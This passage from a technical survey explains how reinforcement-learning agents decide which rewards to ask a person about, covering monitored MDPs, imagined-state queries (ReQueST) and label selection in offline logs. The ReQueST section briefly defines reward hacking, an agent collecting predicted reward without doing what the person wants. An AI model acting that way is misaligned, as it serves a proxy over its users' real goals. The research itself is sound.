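Here T is the number of times the agent has observed an arm, Δ is how far that arm's estimated average is below the best, and the minimum is over the other arms. If an arm is 0.3 below the best after nine observations, then m = 2 × (10 × 0.3)² = 18. With c = 2 and α = 1, the agent keeps asking as long as it expects to lose more than 36 by committing now. With 10,000 rounds left, that is an average loss of 0.0036 per round.

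In simulations with 10,000 rounds and costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across different costs. It also wasn't very sensitive to α. In later tests with two arms, Tucker and colleagues found that the heuristic committed earlier than their own methods and was much more likely to commit to the wrong arm. This did little harm when the arms had similar rewards or the run was short, but their best method did better with larger gaps and longer runs.

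That method uses an upper limit on how much the agent could still lose per round. It requests an observation if the expected drop in this limit, multiplied by the number of rounds remaining, is more than c. This avoids the greedy trap because each observation reduces the agent's uncertainty, and so lowers the limit, even when the agent's choice of arm stays the same.

A simpler rule from the same paper fixes the number of observations in advance. If an ordinary bandit algorithm has a regret of at most K√m after m observed rounds, the total for n rounds is at most about cm + nK/√m, which is smallest at

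m = (nK / 2c)^(2/3).

This achieves the best possible growth rate, but it makes just as many observations when the answer is already obvious. Schur and colleagues' method instead stops observing when no other arm could plausibly be good enough to justify the cost of checking it. It also uses similarities between arms, so it can learn about an arm with a high observation cost by observing similar arms with lower costs. When they raised the cost of observing a single arm, their method's regret hardly changed, while regret rose for both of Tucker and colleagues' methods in the comparison.

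### When it is safe to stop

An agent choosing reward queries can't usually compute the best plan, but it can often tell whether that plan would stop. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, studied programs that decide how many simulations to run before choosing a move. Their results also apply to an agent that asks all its questions before acting and pays the same cost c for each:

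1. If any question has an EMG above c, the best plan asks something too. EMG can make the agent stop too early, but not too late.
2. If no question is worth its cost now, or would be after any further answers, the agent should stop.
3. The best plan asks at most V/c questions on average, where V is the value of learning every reward exactly.

At a cost of 0.1, the path with states A and B fails the second test, because a good answer about A would make the question about B worth 1. At a cost of 0.6, V is 0.5, so by the third result the best plan asks fewer than one question on average. It therefore asks none.

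V also takes fairly little compute to estimate. The agent draws, say, 500 reward functions from its beliefs, finds the best return for each, averages them, and subtracts its current expected return. This means solving about 500 planning problems, however many states there are. If V is below c, the agent can safely stop asking. If V is larger, the agent loses at most V − c by stopping now, since any other plan incurs c at least once.

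That leaves cases where V is well above the cost but no single question is worth asking. Hay and colleagues suggest a "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of further questions, all about the same option. In their test with 25 options and noisy results, it had clearly lower regret than the other methods across a wide range of costs. The one-step rule soon got stuck because no single result could change its choice.

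The blinkered rule also solves the path example, because A and B both concern the same option. The rule assumes that each question affects only one option, but policies on a map usually share states, so it would only be an approximation there. An agent could still use the idea to check whether favorable answers about several states on a rival route would together justify switching to it. If so, the agent can ask about those states one at a time and drop the route as soon as the answers rule it out.

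## States that must be visited before they can be asked about

In most of the examples so far, the robot could ask about the pond from the gate. But sometimes the farmer can judge a place only when the robot is standing in it. The robot then needs control over where it goes, both to get an answer and to use it.

On the farm, asking about the pond is worth 8.64 at the gate but nothing that morning at the pond, because a robot that reaches the pond stays there all morning and can use the answer only on later mornings. Suppose there will be one more morning with the same rewards, and asking subtracts 3 from the return. Asking at the pond today then has a net value of 8.64 − 3 = 5.64, which comes from using the answer tomorrow. The pond track gives the robot a 0.8 chance of reaching the pond and asking, but lowers today's expected return by 1.08. The orchard track loses nothing today and gives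 the robot a 0.2 chance of sliding to the pond, where it can ask. Compared with never asking, the pond track gains 0.8 × 5.64 − 1.08 = 3.43 and the orchard track gains 0.2 × 5.64 = 1.13, so the robot should take the pond track.

In general, the *net value of going to ask* is

p · (V − c) − L,

where p is the chance that the trip reaches the state, V is the value of the answer on arrival, c is the query cost, and L is the return the agent expects to lose by making the trip. V counts only the decisions that the agent still has ahead of it.

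The most valuable question may not be worth travelling to ask. Suppose a robot on another farm can ask about three places, with a penalty of 3 for each question.

| Place | Value of the answer | Chance of arriving | Return lost on the way | Net value of going to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shed | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Meadow | 20 | 0.8 | 2 | 11.6 |
| Island | 50 | 0.3 | 15 | −0.9 |

Since the robot has to travel before it can ask, it should ask about the meadow, though the island would be the better choice if it could ask from home. Trying the island again after a failed trip doesn't help, because each attempt loses 0.9 on average.

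Krueger and colleagues leave L out of their rules for deciding how often to ask about a reward. They suggest adding it, since asking about a state that is hard to reach may take a lot of effort.

The two kinds of control often conflict. The agent can avoid a state with a large control range, and if its current plan does avoid it, going there to ask usually means giving up some return. The agent can ask about an unavoidable state without a detour, but that state's reward can't change the plan unless it is correlated with other rewards.

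### Paying for rewards along the way

In active reinforcement learning, which Krueger and colleagues study, the agent decides whether to accept a penalty for observing the reward when it chooses its action, before it sees the next state. They assume that answers arrive immediately and that the agent can't ask about earlier steps. Someone therefore has to be on call the whole time, which adds expense, and an agent that acts much faster than a person can't get answers in time.

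In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that tries an unfamiliar action sees its reward. Here, trying an action that looks worse is pointless unless the agent asks to see the reward or wants to find out where the action leads. The agent can learn the transitions without asking, so it may do best to explore first and then decide which rewards are worth asking about.

An answer that improves many later decisions can be worth requesting even if it adds little to each one. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates this for an agent that buys advice on its actions from a language model. Suppose the advice costs 3 and has a 0.8 probability of being good, in which case it improves each decision by 0.5. It is worth buying if the agent will use it ten times, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 4, but not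 if the agent will use it only five times, for an expected gain of 2. A rule that values one purchase at a time, as expected myopic gain does, ignores how that purchase affects later ones and, according to the paper, can do arbitrarily badly.

### Why optimism fails

Many exploration methods rely on optimism. The agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried enough is very good, tries it, and lowers its estimate if the reward is less than expected. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example where this fails because the agent never observes a reward lower than it expected, so it never lowers its estimate.

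An agent starts near the left end of a corridor. A coin at the left end gives a small reward and a coin at the right end gives a large one, but the agent sees these rewards only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins, so it takes the nearer one. Because it doesn't see the reward, its estimate stays high and it keeps taking that coin forever. It never pushes the button, because pushing has a known penalty and its estimates for both coins are already as high as they can be.

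The best long-term policy is to take the large coin without pushing the button. But the agent has to push the button at least once to discover this, and pushing it is a bad move under every reward function the agent considers possible. An agent that samples one plausible reward function and acts as if it were true therefore won't push it. An agent that calculates the net value of going to ask can determine that the push is worthwhile if the agent will make enough later trips.

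Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling's own method, Directed Exploration-Exploitation, explores by counting tries instead of using optimism. It finds the state-action pair that the agent has tried least often, and divides the logarithm of the time step by the number of tries. If the result is above a threshold, the agent goes to try that pair. Otherwise it follows its current best policy. With a threshold of 1 and natural logarithms, an agent at step 10,000 keeps exploring until it has tried every pair at least ten times. They prove that the method eventually finds an optimal policy if the agent can observe every reward under some circumstances. But the agent explores everything equally, including states whose rewards couldn't affect its choices.

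### Monitored Markov decision processes

The button is more complicated than a fixed penalty per answer, because pushing it affects what the agent sees many steps later. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives a general model for such cases. In its example, a household robot gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home, but the owner may be out, and the sensors may be broken or not cover every room.

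The model consists of an environment, which is an ordinary MDP, and a *monitor*, a separate process with its own states, actions, transitions and rewards. The monitor determines whether the robot sees the environment's reward or a blank. Its state might record whether the owner is home, and its reward might be negative when monitoring takes someone's time. The robot tries to maximise the sum of both rewards, whether or not it sees them. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the robot can always ask, always gets an answer, and loses the same amount of reward each time it asks.

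A blank means the reward wasn't observed, not that it was zero. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody complains, but the spill is just as bad. Suppose the robot can move between places A and B, losing 10 in one direction and gaining 2 in the other, or between B and C, losing 1 in one direction and gaining 1 in the other. If it treats blanks as zeros, it could ask for monitoring only when it makes the move that gains 2. It would then think each round trip between A and B earns 2, when it actually loses 8.

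Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested several ways of handling missing rewards on a nine-square grid. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 10 for stepping on a penalty square, and lost 0.2 for each step with monitoring on. One version had no penalty squares, and another had a button that switched the monitor on and off.

| What the agent did with a blank | What it learned |
|---|---|
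| Counted it as 0 | To cross penalty squares unmonitored, and turn monitoring on to see the reward at the goal |
| Ignored that step | To pay for monitoring all the time; with the button, to move at random whenever the monitor was off |
| Filled in the average reward it had seen for that state and action | The best policy in all three versions |

The last method works because the monitor doesn't change the reward. Once the robot has seen that a square gives a reward of −10, it can assume the same when nobody is watching. The method provably finds an optimal policy if the agent explores forever, can reach every combination of environment and monitor states from every other, can see each reward in at least some circumstances, and never sees a false one. It took up to twice as long as an agent that saw every reward, with the largest gap when rewards were noisy.

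### When some rewards can never be seen

If no action will ever reveal a particular reward, an agent can't learn which policy is best, however much it explores. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* applies the maximin rule, which assigns every reward that can't be seen its lowest possible value and then picks the best policy. Suppose going up leads to gold, right to a snake, and left to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never find out which. Under this rule, the agent should go up because it must assume there is a snake on the left, even if the treasure is really there.

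The paper's algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, extends an older method that adds a bonus to the estimated reward of anything the agent has rarely tried, then plans as if the total were the true reward. (MBIE-EB stands for "model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus".) The new version plans with

estimated environment reward + βₑ/√Nₑ + estimated monitor reward + βₘ/√Nₘ + β/√N.

Each β sets the size of a bonus. Nₑ counts how often the agent has seen the reward for this environment state and action, Nₘ counts how often it has taken this monitor action in this monitor state, and N counts how often it has tried this combination of states and actions. Visits where the agent sees a blank don't raise Nₑ, so the first bonus shrinks only when the agent learns something about the reward. Separate counts also mean the agent doesn't have to relearn the pond's reward for each monitor state.

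This would leave the agent chasing rewards it can never see, because their bonuses would never shrink. So until the agent has seen a reward at least once, it replaces the estimate and bonus for that reward with the lowest possible value.

As a result, the agent may avoid states whose rewards it could have seen with a little more effort. The algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes in which the agent ignores the task and plans to see rewards it hasn't seen yet. For each combination that has given only blanks, it calculates the highest plausible chance of seeing the reward on the next try. After N blanks, this is 1 − e^(−b/N), where b sets how cautious the estimate is. With b = 5, the chance could be as high as 63% after 5 blanks, but only 10% after 50 and 1% after 500, so the agent gradually gives up on states whose rewards never appear.

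In practice, the number of observing episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, which is about seven of the first thousand with natural logarithms. The proof instead puts all the observing episodes at the start.

#### How many steps it takes

The paper proves that, with high probability, the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best worst-case policy on at most about

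|S| · |A| · H / (ε³ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ρ)

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, counting the monitor's as well as the environment's, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. This was the first such bound for monitored MDPs.

The bound is proportional to 1/ρ because an agent that sees a reward on one try in twenty needs about twenty tries for each observation. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better than this on a simpler bandit problem. Rewards the agent can never see don't count towards ρ, so they don't make the bound infinite.

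#### The Bottleneck test

The paper tests the algorithm on a grid called Bottleneck. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a treasure chest, 0.1 for gold bars, and -10 for a snake. Several other squares also give -10, but the agent can never observe this. A button switches the monitor on or off, and each step with it on gives -0.2. The best worst-case policy is to take the shortest route to the treasure that avoids the snake and the hidden squares, turning the monitor off if it starts on.

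Monitored MBIE-EB learned this policy both when the monitor always worked and when it revealed rewards only 5% of the time, although it took much longer in the second case. Directed Exploration-Exploitation kept visiting the hidden squares because it never corrected its random initial guesses about them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since that method assumes every reward is observable. According to the paper, starting that method with pessimistic guesses would eventually solve the problem. Bottleneck is also designed so that pessimism is correct, because its hidden squares are as bad as possible.

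An agent that already knew how the 5% monitor worked needed 30% fewer steps on average. Across 48 other test problems, Monitored MBIE-EB clearly beat the older method on 43 and did about as well on the other five. Settings were tuned by hand for each environment.

The algorithm is a good way to find out which rewards an agent can see, but in an observing episode it gives no more weight to a reward that could change the plan than to one that couldn't.

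### Learning from similar states

The algorithm treats every state separately, so seeing the reward in one state doesn't help it predict the reward in another. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) instead trains a neural network to predict rewards from what the agent sees. The agent is a simulated robot that waters plants in a room. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one.

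In one test, the robot sees rewards only in the left half of the room. An agent that treated each state separately could never learn whether to water the plants on the right. The network predicts rewards equally well in both halves, and the robot waters the plants in both. So when an agent can't get an answer about a state, it may be able to get one about a similar state instead.

This can also go badly wrong. In another test, they added cacti to the right half of the room, where watering one costs 1. The robot had never seen a cactus reward, and it watered cacti about as often as plants. The network's average squared error was more than two billion times as large on the right as on the left. (The error on the right can't have been much more than 4, since the rewards lie between −1 and 1. The ratio is huge because the error on the left was almost zero.)

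To make the robot more cautious, they trained 500 networks, which tend to disagree about unfamiliar plants. At each step of training the policy, they sampled ten networks and used the one that predicted the worst result. The robot then watered ordinary plants 16% to 29% more often than one trained with a single network. It watered one new kind of plant, the one the single-network robot had watered most, about a fifth as often. The single-network robot's rate for that plant was very uncertain, though, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 8 waterings per episode.

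In these tests, the robot could not ask about a new plant. If it could, disagreement between the networks would help it find questions worth a trip, as long as it also considered whether the answer would change what it does.

### Exploring first and asking later

An agent can avoid making a separate trip for each question by exploring before it asks anything. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, propose a method with two phases:

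1. The agent explores without rewards, going wherever it knows least about the transitions, and records what it does.
2. It picks some of the recorded states and actions, asks a person whether each action was good or bad, and learns a reward function from the answers. It then plans using the recording, without acting again.

To choose each question, the agent considers all the models of the person's answers that make roughly the same predictions for the questions chosen so far. It adds the state and action for which these models' predictions could differ most. This choice doesn't depend on the person's answers, so the agent can hand over all its questions at once.

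If the person later wants a different task done, the agent can reuse the same recording and only has to ask new questions.

#### The number of questions

Kong and Yang prove that, with high probability, the agent finds a nearly optimal policy after about

H · dim² / Δ²

questions, leaving out constants and logarithms. H is the number of steps in an episode. The number dim measures how complicated the person's answers could be, and for a linear model with d features it is at most proportional to d. The margin Δ measures how reliable the answers are. If the person is always right at least 80% of the time, Δ is 0.3. If this falls to 55%, Δ is 0.05 and the bound is 36 times as large.

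The number of questions doesn't depend on how close to optimal the policy has to be. In standard methods, it grows as 1/ε², where ε is the largest acceptable loss. Kong and Yang can avoid this because they make three assumptions:

- *Rewards have only two values, 0 and 1.* The method also works with several evenly spaced values.
- *The true pattern of answers is among the models the agent considers.*
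- *No question is a toss-up.* For every state and action, the chance that the person says "good" differs from one half by more than Δ.

Suppose the farmer calls standing by the pond good 80% of the time. The agent doesn't need to estimate this figure precisely, because any estimate above 50% gives the pond a reward of exactly 1. Once the agent has every reward exactly right, more questions can't improve its policy. It still needs to know the transitions more accurately to get within a smaller ε of the optimum, so the number of exploration episodes grows as 1/ε². If rewards could be any number, a small error in a reward could make the agent choose the wrong one of two similar places, and it would need more answers to rule out smaller errors.

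The bound is useful only if rewards follow a simple pattern, so that each answer is informative about many states. If every state-action pair has its own unrelated reward, dim is the number of pairs and the bound grows with the square of that number. The agent might as well ask about each pair several times.

In simulations with a linear reward, the agent needed about 70 questions to get within 0.02 of the optimum, compared with about 200 when it didn't choose its questions. To get within 0.01, it needed about 150 questions and 2,000 steps of exploration. So the number of questions increased with the accuracy required, at least in this range. The theorem guarantees only that some fixed number of questions is enough for any accuracy.

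Kong and Yang also prove that the same number of questions is enough when someone else made the recording, although the quality of the policy then depends on what the recording covers. More recently, Chaudhari and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues have concentrated on this case.

Exploring first has two disadvantages. The agent tries to learn every reward in the recording, including those that couldn't affect its plan. And while it explores, it has no learned rewards to help it avoid dangerous states.

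### Asking about imagined states

An agent with a model of its environment can ask about a dangerous state without entering it, by showing the person what it would look like to go there. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their version ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It works as follows:

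1. The agent acts at random and uses what happens to train a model of typical starting states and of the results of its actions.
2. It uses the model to invent short trajectories, and the person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. It trains several neural networks to predict these labels, then returns to step 2 until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
4. It plans with the predicted rewards and starts work.

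Calculating the value of each question exactly would be impractical with neural networks, and the agent doesn't know where it will have to work. It therefore invents trajectories to maximise four simpler scores, known as *acquisition functions*:

- *Uncertainty* is the amount of disagreement between the networks.
- *High predicted reward* finds behaviour that the agent wrongly thinks is good. An agent that pursued such mistakes after it started work would be "reward hacking", or collecting predicted reward without doing what the person wants.
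- *Low predicted reward* produces more examples of unsafe behaviour, which would otherwise be rare in the training data.
- *Novelty* is the distance from trajectories the person has already labelled.

The agent makes a separate trajectory for each score. To keep it realistic, the agent maximises

score + λ · log(probability of the trajectory under the model).

A large λ keeps the trajectory close to what could really happen, while λ = 0 allows anything that scores well.

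#### Results

In the navigation test, the agent moves around a square and must reach a goal while avoiding a trap. During training, it starts in the lower left corner, far from the trap. After training, it starts in the upper right corner, with the trap between it and the goal.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues compared ReQueST with two agents that could ask only about states they visited in training. One acted at random and the other followed its current estimate of the reward. Neither learned about the trap, and when they started from the new corner, they fell into it 75% of the time and never reached the goal. The ReQueST agent learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any, and never entered the trap.

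The simulated user's answers also corrected a mistake before the agent started work. The agent's first examples of good behaviour showed it going up and to the right, past the goal, because its initial demonstrations led in that direction. The user labelled these states neutral, and the agent's later examples were inside the goal.

The test was easy for ReQueST. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues programmed the rules of movement into the agent, so it had no dynamics to learn. Each question showed a single step from the start to any point on the map, so the agent could in effect ask about any state before acting, even though it could really move only a hundredth of the square's width at a time. An agent that asked about random points also learned to recognise the trap, though more slowly, so most of the advantage came from being able to ask about unvisited places.

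ReQueST also did better than the other two agents in a car racing game, where it had to learn a model from images. Choosing the questions well did matter in this game, since random trajectories from the same model gave much worse results. Leaving out the low-reward trajectories hurt performance the most, because they provided the examples of driving off the road. In the navigation test, only the uncertainty score mattered.

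When the navigation agents were tested from their original starting corner, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. Imagined states are useful when the agent will meet situations it can't safely or easily reach in training. All the experiments used simulated users who labelled states correctly.

#### Unrealistic questions and wrong models

An imagined trajectory may be so strange that the person can't judge it. In the car racing game, the agent did best when every step followed the model's predictions. Even with a large λ, freely invented images were incomprehensible, so the agent had to start each trajectory from a real image. But in the navigation test, impossible jumps were harmless because the user only had to say whether a point was inside the trap. The agent also needed these jumps, since a realistic step from the training corner couldn't reach the trap.

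Mistakes in the model can also mislead an agent that has learned the rewards perfectly. Suppose a path beside a ditch gives a robot 5 more reward than another route, falling in subtracts 100, and the robot's model gives a 1% chance of slipping. The robot expects to gain 5 − 1 = 4 by taking the path. If the true chance is 10%, it loses 5 on average. Asking the farmer about the ditch can't fix this, because the robot already knows how bad it is to fall in.

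Such mistakes are especially likely near danger, where a careful agent has little experience. Acting at random would give it more experience, but it may then enter the unsafe states that the method is supposed to avoid. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues point out that the agent would need to explore this way only once for many tasks, and that it could learn instead from safe demonstrations or records of past failures. But safe demonstrations don't show what happens after a mistake, so records of failures may be more useful for modelling the edge of the ditch.

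The person can also judge only what the agent's model includes. If the farm robot's model of the pond leaves out the ducks, the farmer may approve an imagined visit without realizing that a real one would disturb their nests. To get the right answer, the robot would have to go to the pond and ask there.

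## Choosing which recorded states to label

When an agent learns from a recording, a person can label any state in the log, so the agent doesn't have to travel to a state to ask about it. But the log may contain thousands of states, and the person may have time to label only a few hundred, so the agent still has to choose which ones to ask about.

Chaudhari and colleagues test ways of choosing in four steps:

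1. Pick B of the states in the log.
2. Fill in the true reward wherever one of those states appears, and zero everywhere else.
3. Run Q-learning on the completed log. This estimates the long-term value of each action by adding its reward to the discounted value of the best action in the next state.
4. Measure the return of the resulting policy under the true rewards.

The *optimality gap* is how far this return falls short of the return from the best possible choice of B states.

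In 2022, Yu and colleagues proposed filling in zero for unlabeled rewards, which often works surprisingly well. But zero may be far from what a sensible agent would expect. Suppose the farm robot can label only one place, the orchard is worth 1, and the pond is worth either 5 or −2. If the robot labels the orchard, it compares 1 with a filled-in 0 for the pond and goes to the orchard, even when the pond is worth 5. If it labels the pond, it compares the pond's value with a filled-in 0 for the orchard, so it correctly goes to the pond when the pond is worth 5 and to the orchard when the pond is worth −2.

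A correct label can lead the robot to a worse choice. If the orchard is worth −1 and the pond −2, a robot that labels only the orchard goes to the pond, because it assumes the unlabeled pond is worth 0.

### Six ways to choose

Three strategies need only the log:

- *Visitation* draws states at random in proportion to how often they appear. An on-policy version adds one state at a time and uses the visits of the policy it has learned so far.
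- *Uniform* gives every state the same chance.
- *Guided* draws partly by visits and partly from the states that lead directly to the one with the highest estimated value. It relies more on the second part as the estimates improve.

The other three can first do practice runs, in which they try a set of labels, learn a policy from it, and get that policy's true return from an evaluator.

- *Brute force* tries every set of B states.
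- *Greedy* repeatedly adds the state that raises the return most.
- *Evolutionary search* adjusts its selection rule over several rounds, towards the selections that scored best.

Choosing 25 states out of 50 by brute force means trying about 126 trillion sets, which would take about 120,000 years at 2,000 sets a minute. Greedy selection needs 950 trials, and the evolutionary search used 50 or 200 in most of the tests. Someone who can score hundreds of complete policies may not need to label states at all, so these strategies are probably more useful for finding out which labels matter than for choosing them in practice.

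### No simple strategy wins everywhere

Chaudhari and colleagues used six small environments and four simplified Atari games. Greedy selection scored the same as brute force in all six environments. This result is most convincing for the smallest, which has 16 states. It isn't clear how they searched every set in some of the larger ones. Guided selection, which needs no practice, did about as well as an evolutionary search with 50 trials. In the games, even a search with 1,000 trials didn't reliably beat guided selection.

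The strategies that need only the log gave very different results in different environments. The table shows the average return.

| Environment | States labelled | Best set | Guided | Visitation | On-policy visitation | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms | 50% | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| CliffWalk | 10% | −96 | −1,249 | −1,262 | −392 | −1,157 |

In TwoRooms, the optimality gap is 0.28 for uniform selection and 0.83 for guided selection. In CliffWalk, it is 296 for on-policy visitation and 1,061 for uniform selection.

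In CliffWalk, the agent must cross a grid without falling off a cliff. On-policy visitation probably does well there because it corrects its own mistakes. If the agent estimates a reward of 0 for stepping off the edge, its policy may lead it there. The strategy is then likely to label the edge and reveal the penalty.

In Breakout, selecting states by visitation beat selecting them uniformly at every labelling budget. With about 15% of states labelled, the states selected by visitation had six times as much total reward as those selected uniformly, because the recorded player often had the paddle lined up with the ball.

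### Does the doorway need a label?

TwoRooms has two rooms of 25 squares joined by a doorway. The agent starts in one room and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the result to the doorway. They argue that strategies based on visits tend to overlook bottlenecks, which appear rarely in the log, even though the agent needs labels for them early on.

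This conflicts with the earlier finding that a state's reward is useless if the agent has to pass through it anyway. It also can't explain these scores, because the doorway's true reward is 0 and the method fills in 0 for any unlabelled state, so labelling the doorway changes nothing.

Only the labels that record the reward of 1 for reaching the goal matter. This set-up assigns each reward to the state where the agent acts, so the 1 appears in the squares next to the goal. If the goal is in a corner, it has two such squares, and labelling either should be enough. Labelling a random share p of the states would then succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which is very close to the observed success rate.

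| States labelled | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted return | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Uniform selection | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Uniform selection seems to do better because it is more likely to find the goal. Until guided selection finds a reward, every estimated value is zero, so it has no basis for choosing states. When it picked some states at random first, its return with half the states labelled rose from 0.17 to as much as 0.60.

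#### A different learning rule

The doorway does matter under a second learning rule that Chaudhari and colleagues tried. The agent estimates values only for labelled states, and an unlabelled state passes no value back to the states before it. In unlabelled states, the agent copies the policy that produced the log, which acted at random about half the time.

Suppose a path runs from A to B to C, and C leads to the goal. If only A and C have labels, the agent at A can't tell that the goal lies ahead. A label on B connects them, even if the answer is 0 and the agent could have guessed it, because it lets the agent use transitions that were already in its log. A Bayesian agent with a map can use those transitions without the label, so it has no reason to ask about B.

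Under this rule, the best set of labels in TwoRooms gives a return of 0.31 with 10% of states labelled and 0.95 with 30%. With zeros filled in, the best set gives 1.00 at 10%. Uniform selection falls to 0.04 with half the states labelled, because a random half rarely includes an unbroken path.

The rule for handling missing rewards can also change which strategy is best. TwoRooms-Trap adds six traps that end the run with a penalty of 100. With 30% of states labelled and zeros filled in, uniform selection scores −29 and guided selection scores −46. Under the second rule, uniform selection scores −54 and guided selection scores −41. The advice to spread labels widely around bottlenecks therefore depends on this rule. In CliffWalk, by contrast, guided selection beats uniform selection under both rules once the budget reaches 30%.

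CliffWalk also shows that filling in 0 for unlabelled states works badly when most true rewards are negative. In the standard version, every step gives a reward of −1, so unlabelled states look better than labelled ones. With 70% of states labelled, visitation scored −100 in every run, presumably because the agent wandered safely until time ran out. Even the best set of that size scored only −66, although −13 is possible.

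### What the best label sets have in common

Chaudhari and colleagues found three patterns in the best sets:

- *States on good paths.* In an environment without chance, the best set starts with the goal and then adds states that keep the agent on a high-return route.
- *States that aid recovery.* In a tree where 15% of moves go the wrong way, the set also includes states close to the best route, so the agent knows what to do after a slip.
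- *Penalty states.* Traps and holes get labels early, even when the budget is small.

The first two patterns fit the idea that a state's reward matters more if good policies often visit that state. The third depends largely on the agent assuming that unknown rewards are 0. Such an agent has no reason to avoid a trap it hasn't asked about, whereas one that expected unfamiliar holes to be bad might stay away without asking.

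The patterns also come from hindsight, because nobody can pick out the penalty states before knowing where the penalties are. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest guessing which states these are from demonstrations or knowledge of the task.

Careful choice of which states to label can't make up for a poor log. In Breakout, a log made by following an expert 30% of the time contained 26,255 different states. Labelling 15% of them gave a score of 16.3, compared with 17.8 for labelling them all. A log of pure expert play had only 3,535 states and gave a score of 5.6 even with every state labelled. A log of random play had 99,254 states but gave a score of 0.8. A log therefore needs both variety and the situations that arise in good play.

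### Keeping the labels to predict other rewards

In these tests, labeling one state does not change the reward the agent assumes for any other. In November 2026, three of the four researchers removed this restriction. Zhang and colleagues fit a reward model to the labels and use it to predict rewards for the unlabeled states in the log. They choose which states to label with a method called SURE ("successor-guided uncertainty reduction").

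Each state-action pair s has a list of features φ(s), and the model assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. It estimates the weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The formulas below use

c(t, s) = φ(t)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s),

where Λ is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all the labelled pairs. This number measures how much a label on s would tell the model about t. The model's uncertainty about s itself is σ(s), where σ(s)² = c(s, s).

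The model then fills in a cautious reward, which is its prediction minus α · σ(s), or 0 if that is negative. The multiplier α is large enough that, with high probability, the cautious reward is below the true one by no more than 2α · σ(s), assuming true rewards are never negative.

#### Splitting the loss

Zhang and colleagues compare the learned policy with the optimal one. They split the loss in return into three parts:

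1. *How much the cautious rewards undervalue the optimal policy.* This is at most 2α · σ(s) for each visit that the optimal policy makes to s.
2. *How far the learned policy falls short under the cautious rewards.* This depends on how well the log covers the environment, and labels can't change the limit on it.
3. *How much the cautious rewards overvalue the learned policy.* This is never above zero, because cautious rewards are too low.

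Dropping the third part gives

loss ≤ data term + (2α / (1 − γ)) · √(average of σ² over the optimal policy's visits).

Labels can reduce only the last term, so the agent should ask about rewards that are uncertain and that the optimal policy often collects.

However, the third part matters because adding it to the first gives the sum over s of the true reward minus the cautious one, multiplied by the *difference* in visits between the optimal policy and the learned one. The farm robot visits the gate once under either policy, so an error in the gate's reward cancels out of this sum, but the bound still counts it in full. A rule based on the bound can therefore use labels on unavoidable states. Lindner and colleagues' method avoids this by using the difference in visits.

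#### The gain from one label

Let μ(t) be the weight the agent gives to t, ideally the optimal policy's share of visits. Labelling s reduces the weighted average of σ² by exactly

gain(s) = Σ μ(t) · c(t, s)² ÷ (1 + σ(s)²), summed over all t.

As in Lindner and colleagues' method, the gain doesn't depend on the answer.

If every place has its own feature and λ = 1, the formula becomes μ(s) ÷ ((n + 1)(n + 2)), where n is the number of labels s already has. Suppose the orchard track is optimal, so the robot spends 72% of its visits in the orchard, 18% at the pond and 10% at the gate. The first label is worth 0.36 in the orchard, 0.09 at the pond and 0.05 at the gate. A second orchard label is worth 0.12 and a third 0.06, so the robot should label the orchard twice before the pond. The gate also has a positive score, although no answer about it could change the robot's route.

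With fixed weights, an agent that always picks the state with the largest gain can bring the average of σ² below 2d/B after B labels, where d is the number of features. The corresponding part of the loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√B, so halving it takes about four times as many labels.

#### A stand-in for the optimal policy

The agent doesn't know the optimal policy's visits, because it would need the rewards to work them out. SURE uses its current policy instead. After 64 random labels, it repeats these steps:

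1. Fit the cautious rewards, then learn a policy and its values from the completed log.
2. Take the recorded state-action pairs with the highest values as targets. The experiments used between 5 and 64 of them.
3. Score every unlabelled pair by how strongly the current policy leads from it to the targets.
4. Combine these scores with how often each pair appears in the log, giving the log a weight of 10%. Call the result ρ(s).
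5. Label the 64 pairs with the highest ρ(s) · σ(s)² ÷ (1 + σ(s)²).

Step 3 uses *successor features*, the expected discounted total of the features the policy will encounter from a given point. If every state has its own feature, these are the expected discounted visits to each state from that point.

SURE measures how well s leads to a target, while the theorem requires a measure of how often the optimal policy reaches s from the start. A dead-end lane can therefore score highly if the robot would walk from there to the goal, even if no good route from the start uses the lane. The 1/√B result doesn't cover SURE either, because SURE changes its weights every round and replaces the exact gain with a simpler score.

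### How well SURE works

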